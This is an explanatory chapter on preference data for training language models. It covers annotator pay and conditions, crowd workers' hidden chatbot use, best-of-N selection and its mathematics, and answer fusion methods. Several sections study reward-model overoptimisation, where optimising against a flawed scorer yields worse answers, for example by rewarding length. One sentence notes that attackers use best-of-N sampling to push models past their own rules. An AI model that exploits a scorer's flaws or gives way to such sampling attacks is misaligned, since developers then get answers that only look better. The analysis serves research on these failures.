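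Hourly pay varies widely. Gold reports that experts can earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour. Katya, a former journalist, found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* reports that Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, earns as much from 20 hours of training AI as from 40 hours at her job, so in her case a developer has to offer about twice her usual hourly rate.

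These figures show strong demand, but not how much the price of a comparison has risen. Mercor may have taken business from its rivals, and much of its work isn't comparison. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Kozak belongs to a team of about 40 that writes tasks based on fictional cases, such as preparing the developmental history of a pupil who needs extra support. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third fills in further information. Several paid professionals may therefore work on a single example. This work also uses demonstrations again, now written by people who know the subject.

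The supply of good judges is harder to estimate than the demand for them. Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of applicants, according to Bianet, and OpenAI took fewer than 10% of those who applied to write GDPval tasks. These low rates may mean that good judges are scarce, or only that many unsuitable people apply. But many experts already have demanding jobs. El Cronista describes a hospital doctor who works 50 to 60 hours a week and does about ten more for Mercor on her days off.

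Questions of taste need a wider range of skilled judges. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to make a model funnier. Foody told CNN that people disagree about what is funny, so the company would need experts who understand humour in different places.

### Conditions that make judgements worse

High pay doesn't guarantee careful work if the project is badly run. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, who worked for a leading AI developer through a recruiter. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers received nothing for tasks that ran over the limit. The workforce tripled, and tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. The marking criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered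 questions about them.

Under these rules, a judge who stops to check a doubtful claim risks losing the pay for the whole task. With a shorter time limit, fewer judges check, which is how the false answer won in the Great Wall example. When the criteria change, two annotators may also disagree only because they worked in different weeks.

Irregular work can also leave judges tired. A post on the blog Almost Social (2026) quotes Josh Dzieza's reporting for The Verge and New York Magazine, in which workers learned at 7 p.m. that tasks were coming. One asked whether there would be time to sleep, but nobody answered, and the workers exchanged tips for staying awake. 凤凰网 reports that Katya's first project stopped after two days and was soon cancelled, so when the next one started on a Sunday evening, she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

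These accounts come from only a few people and don't show how many errors such conditions cause. But a developer who pays for an hour of expert attention may not get it if the vendor's rules reward speed.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also save time by handing the task to a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

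In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. They estimated that about a third of the summaries came from a model. In a second experiment, the share was 27.6% when they did nothing to discourage model use. It fell to 15.9% when they told workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy into a chatbot.

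The summaries that appeared to come from models kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones, but they also resembled one another more. A developer who wants a good summary may not mind if an annotator uses a model, but one who wants to know what people prefer should, because they are then paying for human judgement and getting a model's output.

More recent estimates of how many crowd workers use models vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey about drones and looked for signs of model use, such as pasted text. They suspected fewer than 10% of the Prolific participants of using a model, but more than 80% of those on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used a model. Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so a high approval rate was little protection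 against model use.

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with the same people's work on Prolific. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, help from it appeared in only 1% of 712,930 submissions. The rate did not rise in more than three years.

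This is compatible with the earlier estimates. Summarising a scientific abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a model, so workers have more reason to cheat on it than on most tasks. The 1% also excludes other chatbots, which about three-quarters of these people used more than once a month. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker does.

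Three of the findings matter particularly for preference data. First, Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text, but more than half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or another fixed kind of answer, which has no writing style by which to detect AI use. Second, help from ChatGPT was more common on longer and better-paid tasks. Expert comparisons are also longer and better paid, though the study did not cover platforms like Mercor. Third, researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI, which helps to explain why approval rates are so uninformative.

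Preventing workers from using models can also reduce the quality of their work. When Veselovsky and colleagues directly told workers not to use a model, their summaries included fewer key terms, even among those that seemed to be written by humans. Xu and Malkin found that blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk, though on Prolific they detected no model use after simply asking workers to avoid it.

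Removing the people who submit the most assisted work looks more promising. Sehgal and colleagues found that 21 of the 408 people produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and that the overall rate falls to 0.4% without them. But someone first has to identify those people by comparing their work across many tasks, which also takes labour.

### A budget for 10,000 comparisons

A budget with illustrative inputs shows how these costs add up. An ordinary comparison takes two minutes at $20 an hour, and an expert one takes an hour at $100. A second judge checks a fifth of the pairs, and the developer repeats the exercise for five versions of the model.

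| | Ordinary comparisons | Expert comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Working time for 10,000 | 333 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Cost of 10,000 | $6,667 | $1,000,000 |
| With a second judge for a fifth of them | $8,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Repeated for five versions of the model | $40,000 | $6,000,000 |

The expert comparisons cost 150 times as much. The higher wage accounts for a factor of 5 and the longer time for a factor of 30, so a developer would save more by making answers quicker to check than by finding cheaper experts. GDPval's prices work out at about $47 an hour. At that rate, the costs in the expert column would fall by roughly half but still be about 70 times as high.

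Expert comparisons also require more people. If each person works 20 hours a week, three annotators can finish the ordinary comparisons within a six-week contract, but the expert ones need more than 80 specialists. At these rates, $500,000 buys 750,000 ordinary comparisons or 5,000 expert ones, before the vendor takes its share.

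## Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection draws N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that a judge or reward model rates highest. When N is more than a handful, the judge is nearly always a reward model, because generating extra answers takes far less effort than having people judge them.

The method works because a model's answers to one prompt vary in quality. If a model writes 64 poems about the Moon landing, most will be ordinary for that model, but the best will typically beat about 98 in 100 of the poems it would write for that prompt. The model rarely writes a poem that good in a single try, but picking the best of 64 makes such poems the usual result without changing the model. Attackers also use best-of-N, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) as an effective way to get models to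 break their own rules.

### How much better the best answer is

Suppose that the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and measure quality in standard deviations from the average. For two answers of quality X and Y,

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The better of two scores equals the pair's average plus half the gap between them. On average, the first part equals the overall mean. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between two independent scores averages 2/√π, or 1.13, standard deviations, so the better of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

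With more answers, the best one falls below some level x only if all N do. If Φ(x) is the share of answers below x, this happens with probability Φ(x)^N. Differentiating gives the distribution of the best answer, and its average is

E(max) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x. A computer gives the following values:

| Candidates | Average quality of the best | Chance that it beats a fresh answer |
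|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 98.5% |

The last column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If one more answer is added to the N candidates, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the original N beats the new one with probability N/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-N can never do better than this. For N = 64 the formula gives 98.5%, but WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat single answers from the same model only 68% of the time. Some of the gap must come from the people who judged the results, since they often disagreed with one another, and some from the reward model's mistakes.

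The gains also slow down quickly. Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.74, while the next 48 candidates add less than 0.6. For large N, the best answer's lead grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln N).

The standard deviation here measures the spread in quality among one model's answers to one prompt. If the answers are all about equally good, even an improvement of 2.34 standard deviations may be too small for any reader to notice.

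### When the judge makes mistakes

A real judge sees a score that only partly reflects quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the simplest case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. The average quality of the answers with a given score is then a fixed fraction of that score:

fraction = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

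Suppose that scores correlate with quality at c = 0.5. The noise then has three times the variance of quality, so the fraction is a quarter, and scores are spread twice as widely as quality. The highest of 64 scores averages 2 × 2.34 = 4.69, but the answer behind it is only 4.69 / 4 = 1.17 standard deviations better than average. That is half of what a perfect judge would gain. For any correlation, the same steps give

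gain = c × E(max)

The correlation also determines how often the judge puts a random pair in the right order. For two answers, the difference in score correlates with the difference in quality at c as well. We can picture the two differences as arrows whose angle has cosine c. The judge errs when a line drawn at random separates them, which happens with a probability of that angle divided by π. So

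P(right order) = 1 − arccos(c)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

At c = 0.5 this is 1/2 + 1/6, or 67%.

| Correlation c | Pairs in the right order | Gain, N = 4 | Gain, N = 16 | Gain, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.93 | 1.59 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

A judge who picks the better answer in two out of three pairs still captures half of the possible gain. Improving the judge can also raise the gain as much as adding many more candidates. With 16 candidates, raising c from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts the gain from 0.88 to 1.32, and the weaker judge would need about 150 candidates to reach the same gain.

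We can estimate where a person would fall in this table from how often people agree. Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on two samples from one model, the kind of pair a judge must compare in best-of-N. If two judges' errors are independent, their scores correlate at c². By the same rule, they would then agree 65% of the time when c is about 0.67. Such a judge would order 74% of these pairs correctly and capture two-thirds of the possible gain. This is encouraging, but the estimate is probably too high, because judges also share biases.

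All of this assumes that the candidates are independent draws, that quality follows a bell curve, and that scores predict quality as well among the highest scores as among ordinary ones. If these assumptions hold, drawing more candidates never does harm. In practice any of them can fail, and failure of the last is the most dangerous, because best-of-N selects only for the highest scores.

### How hard selection pushes

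To see how far a judge can be trusted, researchers need to measure how strongly they are relying on it. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much selection has changed the probabilities of the model's answers. For each answer that selection returns, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before, and then average these logarithms. The penalty in InstructGPT's training used the same log ratio.

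For best-of-N the measure has a short derivation. Rank everything the model might write from 0 (the lowest score) to 1 (the highest), and call an answer's rank u. A fresh answer is equally likely to have any rank. Selection makes an answer of rank u exactly N · u^(N−1) times as likely, because the other N − 1 candidates must all rank below it. The average logarithm of this factor is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), and for the winning answer log u averages −1/N. So

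KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Stiennon and colleagues list values of 1.2, 3.2 and 5.2 for the selections they ran with N = 8, 64 and 512. Each eightfold increase in N adds about 2.

The formula measures how strongly selection shifts the answers, not whether it improves them. A judge who always picked the candidate last in alphabetical order would shift them just as much as a careful judge would.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is also only an upper limit. Their example is a model that can give just two answers, one good and one bad, each half the time. Best-of-N returns the bad answer only if all N draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. The good answer's probability can at most double, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. But the formula gives 3.2 for N = 64 and keeps growing with N. It is too high because it doesn't account for duplicates, and a second copy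 of the good answer gives the judge no further choice.

If the model gives no single answer a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With 64 candidates and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.008. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long answers, which almost never repeat word for word, but it can be badly wrong for short answers such as a date or "yes". Even for long answers, it counts two wordings of the same advice as different, although a reader might consider them equivalent.

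Selection can also be measured in bits. *good ai samples*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, describes people who use generative models as editors or curators, and discusses how many bits of information their choices contribute. Picking one of 64 candidates takes at most 6 bits, the same as six yes-or-no answers. The KL divergence of 3.2 nats is only 4.6 bits. It would be 6 bits if the winner always came from the top 1/64 of what the model can write, but some batches contain nothing that good.

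Six bits is very little compared with the information in a page of text, and the model supplies the rest. A curator can contribute more by choosing after each paragraph. Picking the best of four continuations for each of ten paragraphs contributes up to 20 bits, as many as picking from about a million complete answers, but the curator reads only 40 paragraphs. The result won't be the best of a million, because a promising paragraph can lead to a weak ending. But according to Beirami and colleagues, selecting block by block generally achieves results similar to selecting among complete answers, with a tenth as many candidates.

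Best-of-N can come close to the largest quality gain possible for a given change to the model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if quality is normally distributed, no method that moves a model by a divergence of K can raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations. For the divergence of best-of-64, this limit is 2.52 standard deviations. With a perfect judge, best-of-64 gains 2.34, or 93% of the limit.

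### Training a model on its own best answers

Best-of-N produces N answers every time somebody asks a question, whereas rejection sampling produces the extra answers only during training. The developer draws several answers to each training prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the model on it, as if an annotator had written it.

Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling for the early versions of Llama 2's chat model, and later added PPO on top. PPO draws one answer per prompt, each from the most recently updated version of the model. Rejection sampling draws many answers per prompt, but all the answers in a round come from the same version. The team sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on the best of its answers. For the smaller models, these were closer to demonstrations from a stronger model than to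 the best of their own answers.

To show the potential benefit, Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and the median reward among up to 100 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grows, the median stays flat while the maximum keeps rising. They interpret the gap as what the model could gain by learning from its best answers. But the gap is measured in the reward model's units, and part of it is noise, because selecting for high reward favors errors in the scores as well as quality. If the correlation between reward and quality were 0.5, three-quarters of the gap would be noise.

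The gap also depends on the temperature. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which raises the chance of an exceptional one but can lower the average quality. Meta found that the best temperature changed during training because RLHF in effect rescaled it, so the team had to readjust it between versions. For a model trained with RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers.

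At first, each version learned only from answers by the version before it. The reward kept improving, but the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing lines that rhyme. Touvron and colleagues noticed this by reading the answers, and suspected forgetting, the loss of old skills as a model learns new ones. This could happen because each round of rejection sampling trains only on answers that the latest model writes and the reward model scores highly. If few of those answers rhyme well, the next model will write fewer good rhymes, leaving even fewer to choose from in the following round.

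To stop the model from losing skills between rounds, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training set. Touvron and colleagues say that this improved performance considerably and dealt with the problem, but they give no figures. Reusing old answers protects only skills that the model once had and that the reward model rewarded in at least one round.

Selection also becomes much stronger when it is repeated over several rounds. If a model learns to reproduce its winners perfectly and the reward model stays the same, the probability that an answer falls below quantile u of the original model's answers is u^16 after one round of best-of-16. After a second round it is (u^16)^16 = u^256, which is equivalent to best-of-256 from the original model. Five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, though the developer has drawn only 80 answers per prompt. This overstates the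 effect for Llama 2, because real models imitate imperfectly and Meta updated its reward models between rounds. But a developer who never draws more than 16 candidates at a time may still be relying very heavily on the judge.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Independent noise in the score reduces the gain but never turns it into a loss. Stiennon and colleagues did see a loss when they trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some hard. Annotators compared the models' summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

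Measuring this overoptimisation precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward and used that model to label 100,000 comparisons. On these comparisons they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used the smaller models to select answers and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

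For best-of-N, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after testing up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If quality peaked at 64 candidates, the gain would not disappear until about 890,000. A developer who draws a few dozen answers to each question is therefore fairly safe. The five rounds of rejection sampling above would have gone past that point if the developer had never updated the reward model.

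Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model than best-of-N can. One of Stiennon's overtrained models had a divergence of 250, which best-of-N could reach only with more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the two distances aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways that affect neither the score nor the quality. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N and PPO at the same average reward, annotators rated their answers about equally good. In Gao's experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak quality than best-of-N.

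Noise alone could only slow the rise in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection will then find answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Stiennon's reward models had this kind of bias. People edited summaries to improve them, and the team checked whether the largest reward model tested preferred the new version. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model and other people each preferred it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%.

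ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, deteriorated similarly. It matched annotators' choices on about 57% of pairs from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained on human feedback. By the arcsine rule, its correlation with people's choices had fallen from about 0.2 to zero, so using it to select summaries would not have improved them. When Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one with the highest score, quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE than with their reward models, and at a much lower level.

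A better reward model postpones the decline. In Gao's experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in InstructGPT's training, only stopped the process earlier. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k stages, with fresh comparisons for each, would raise the final quality by βd · log k. They didn't test this, but it fits Meta's experience with Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues checked that model with a separate reward model trained on public data, found no sign of overoptimisation, and thought their regular updates might be the reason.

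These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now old. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 to measure how much selection a given number of comparisons can support. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the number of candidates at which true quality peaked.

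The peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

In the simplest case, the achievable gain is proportional to √(log M). In the previous section's budget, $500,000 bought either 750,000 ordinary comparisons or 5,000 expert ones. If every comparison is equally informative about quality, having 150 times as many raises the achievable gain by only 26%. Where experts notice faults that laypeople miss, the expert set could easily be the better purchase. The theory also implies that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant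 comparisons. Using fewer candidates misses possible improvements, and using more risks overoptimisation.

Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too, and that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fits the results well, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

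In all of these simulations, the same standard produces the comparisons and measures the result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out another source of failure, the difference between what annotators choose and what they want.

### Right answers that the judge passes over

Quality doesn't follow a bell curve when an answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose that a model solves a hard problem only once in 100 attempts. The chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

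1 − (1 − p)^N

which for p = 0.01 is 63% with 100 attempts and over 99.9% with 1,000. The model looks far more capable by this count than it does on a single attempt. But a user needs one answer, and someone has to recognise the right one.

Suppose that a checker passes every right answer and also, by mistake, a share f of the wrong ones, and that the developer picks at random among the answers that pass. However many candidates there are, the chance of picking a right one can't exceed

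p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The table shows how often the developer ends up with a right answer when p is 1%.

| Wrong answers that pass | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 61% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 44% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 6% | 9% | 9% |

If a model answers correctly once in 100 attempts, a checker that rejects 90% of wrong answers will still pass about 99 of them in a sample of 1,000, along with about ten right ones. Sampling beyond the first few dozen candidates is wasted, because the right answer is almost certainly among them but will almost certainly not be selected. Voting doesn't help either, since an answer that appears once in 100 attempts will seldom be the most common.

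The benefit of drawing many answers therefore depends on how rarely the checker accepts a wrong one. A program that checks formal proofs accepts essentially no wrong answers, so a developer can benefit from drawing thousands of attempts. People do much worse on ordinary code. Even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues' judges approved about 30% of one set of wrong programs. If judges like these also approved every correct program, and one candidate in ten were correct, they would end up with a correct program at most 27% of the time, compared with 10% if they took the first candidate.

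The table also assumes that the checker's mistakes on different answers are independent. If the checker always accepts a particular plausible error, and the model often makes that error, the results are worse than the table shows.

### Candidates that are too alike

More candidates help only so far as they differ. Part of an answer's quality comes from what the model knows and how it usually writes, and all the candidates share this part. Selection can act only on the rest. If a share s of the variance in quality is common to all the candidates, the expected gain becomes

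gain = c × √(1 − s) × E(max)

When candidates share three-quarters of their variance, the gain from picking the best one is half as large. Even with a perfect judge, picking the best of 64 such candidates gains only 1.17 standard deviations, about as much as picking the best of five independent ones.

This is a practical concern because, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note, language models often struggle to produce varied creative writing. They add that earlier tests of variety seldom went beyond narrow tasks, such as generating random names or numbers, or beyond repeated sampling from a single model. To study the problem more broadly, they built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,000 entries.

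A developer can raise the temperature, as Meta did, or draw candidates from several models. *TaP* used 65 models per prompt. Different models are likely to have different gaps in their knowledge, so one may give the right date for the Moon landing where another always gives 1959. But a weak model adds variety mostly among the worst answers. If half of 16 candidates come from a model whose answers are far worse, the best answer will nearly always be one of the other eight, and the best of eight averages 1.42, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16. Answers from other models are also off-policy, so they are less informative about what the model in training gets wrong.

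Jiang and colleagues are also concerned that people's own thinking could become less varied if they keep reading similar outputs, whichever developer's model they use. If different models resemble one another, pooling them adds less independence than pooling the same number of dissimilar models.

Comparing similar candidates also fails to show some of what people want. Suppose someone asks how to settle a quarrel with a parent, and all the candidates recommend a frank talk. Annotators who would rather wait, or ask a relative to mediate, have no way to show that preference. They will choose the clearest or kindest version of the same advice, and the reward model will learn about clarity and kindness. Collecting more comparisons of these candidates, even from a wider range of people, would not reveal the disagreement about what to do.

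## Merging several answers into one

Best-of-N can never return anything better than its best candidate, so if every candidate contains a mistake, the one it returns does too. A judge who may also write doesn't have that limit. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) divides methods for combining answers into selection, which keeps one answer, and fusion, which merges several into a new one. Editing is between the two, since the judge keeps one candidate but changes it.

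### Three plans for a day in Paris

Suppose a vegetarian is spending a Tuesday in Paris, wants to see an art museum, and must catch an evening train at the Gare de Lyon. A model generates three plans.

| Plan | Museum | Lunch | Station | Useful extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Louvre | Vegetarian café | Gare de Lyon | Leave the luggage in a locker at the station |
| B | Musée d'Orsay | Vegetarian café | Gare du Nord | Buy a timed museum ticket in advance |
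| C | Musée d'Orsay | Steakhouse | Gare de Lyon | Walk along the Seine after lunch |

Every plan has one error. The Louvre is closed on Tuesdays, the train doesn't leave from the Gare du Nord, and a steakhouse is a poor choice for a vegetarian.

Selection returns one of these plans unchanged. A careful judge would probably take plan C, because it is easier to find another restaurant than another train, but the traveller still gets a plan with an error. A majority vote on whole plans ends in a three-way tie. A vote on each part does better, since the Musée d'Orsay, the vegetarian café and the Gare de Lyon each win by two to one, and all three are right. Fusion can also keep the locker, the ticket and the walk, which the vote drops because only one plan mentions each of them.

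The size of this advantage depends on how many parts an answer has. Suppose that there are m parts and that each is right with probability q, independently of the other parts and the other candidates. With N candidates,

chance that some candidate is entirely right = 1 − (1 − q^m)^N

chance that every part is right in at least one candidate = (1 − (1 − q)^N)^m

If an answer has five parts, each independently right with probability q = 0.7, the whole answer is right 17% of the time. With three candidates, at least one is entirely right 42% of the time, but every part is right in at least one candidate 87% of the time. A majority vote on each part gets all five right 30% of the time.

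Merging reaches 87% only if the editor always recognises the right version of a part. All three candidates get a given part right 34% of the time, and only one or two do 63% of the time. If the editor picks the right version of a disputed part with probability t, the part ends up right with probability 0.34 + 0.63t. At t = 0.9, all five parts are right 62% of the time. At t = 0.8, the figure is 44%, barely more than a perfect judge would achieve by selecting one of the three answers whole.

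### Annotators who edit

For Llama 3 (2024), Meta let annotators choose between candidate answers and then edit the preferred one to improve it. The edited answer ranked above the chosen answer, which ranked above the rejected one, so a single prompt could yield three comparisons instead of one.

Comparing the edited answer with the chosen one can be especially informative, because they differ only in what the annotator changed. If the annotator prefers plan C to plan A, the reason could be the museum, the lunch or the walk. Replacing the steakhouse in plan C with a café then gives the reward model two plans that differ only in lunch. The edited plan can also serve as a demonstration, and editing takes less work than writing one from scratch.

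This ranking is correct only if every edit improves the answer. In Stiennon and colleagues' test of edited summaries, a second reader preferred the original between a tenth and a quarter of the time, so a similar share of these rankings could put the wrong answer first.

Editing also brings back some of the difficulty of writing, for example when an annotator tries to fix the oxygen line in Llama 2's poem. An annotator who doesn't know that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays won't correct a plan to visit it that day, and may even introduce the mistake into a correct plan.

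### Comments that a model turns into a revision

A person who can see what is wrong with an answer but can't write a better one may be able to describe the problem and leave the writing to a model. The best evidence that such comments help comes from political discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) introduced the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

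About five people each write their views privately on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model merges these views into many draft statements for the whole group. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to decide which drafts the group sees. The members rank those drafts and criticise the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

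To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time, the same rate at which people preferred WebGPT's selected answers to its demonstrators'. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus for each winning statement, but they weren't professionals. The machine also chose from many drafts. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

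This comparison left out the criticisms, which Tessler and colleagues tested separately. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first winner between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured it only because they had put effort into writing criticisms. So in another experiment everyone wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the new statements. The groups ranked those statements higher, so the criticisms had improved the text.

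The criticisms also gave minority views more weight. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Choosing the best of the members' own opinions would have meant adopting one person's view. After the discussions, the larger side's lead on a question had grown by about eight percentage points. Reading one another's opinions without a mediator had no such effect.

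The participants judged whether they could endorse a statement, not whether it was true. The machine cannot check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Private exchanges with a machine give people little chance to build relationships with one another.

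### Models that merge models' answers

People can't edit or comment on every answer, so most work on fusion uses a model to merge them. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, had eleven open models answer each request. A small model ranked the answers by comparing all 55 pairs. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, then read the request and the top three answers and wrote a new one. The researchers had trained it for this task by having it reproduce reference answers.

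Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, merged answers without special training. Six open models answer the request. Each model then reads all six answers and writes an improved one, having been told that some of the material may be biased or wrong. Finally, one model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, reads the six improved answers and writes the last version, so the system writes 13 answers for each one the user sees.

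Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, reduced merging to a single step. One large model, usually the 111-billion-parameter Command A, read five candidates, compared their strengths and weaknesses, and wrote a fused answer. In early trials, they found that the model should be told to leave out the worst parts as well as keep the best. For comparison, a reward model picked one of the same five candidates.

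| Test | Judge or measure | Single model | Selection | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Ren and Lin, 11 candidates | Average rank according to ChatGPT (lower is better) | 3.90 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Wang and colleagues, 6 models | Wins against GPT-4's answers, according to a GPT-4 judge | 51.3% | lower than fusion | 65.1% |
| Khairi and colleagues, 5 models, open requests | Wins against Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to GPT-4o | 57.9% | 61.0% | 65.4% |
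| Khairi and colleagues, 5 models, geography | Share of right answers | 48.9% | 49.8% | 58.6% |

Most of LLM-Blender's gain came from selecting answers, which improved the average rank by 0.70. Merging them added another 0.19. Even that may overstate the benefit of merging, because ChatGPT was the judge, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written about 93% of the reference answers in the dataset. The merging model may have gained partly by learning to write in a style that the judge favours. Jiang, Ren and Lin say they couldn't afford a large human evaluation.

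The gain from Mixture-of-Agents looks larger. After a correction for length, it won 65.1% of comparisons, while GPT-4o won 57.5%. Without the correction, it won 59.8%, less than the 62.3% that WizardLM, the best of the six models, won on its own. How much the mixture improved on its strongest member therefore depends a good deal on whether the correction is right. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat did significantly worse when it only picked one of the candidates instead of merging them, so merging itself helped.

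The geography test is the best evidence of the four because its questions have known answers, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste. It also helps check whether fused answers are better only because a strong model writes them. Command A alone answered 40.5% of the questions correctly, the lowest score of the five models, but its fused answers were correct 58.6% of the time. It must have drawn on knowledge in the candidate answers that it couldn't produce alone.

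Fusion can also beat perfect selection, though not usually. Khairi and colleagues tested this on translation from English into ten languages, comparing the fused translation with whichever of the five candidates scored highest on the automatic metric used for evaluation. Fusion scored higher in German, Russian and Chinese, and the best candidate scored higher in the other seven. But nobody has a perfect selector in practice, and fusion beat selection by the reward model in all ten languages.

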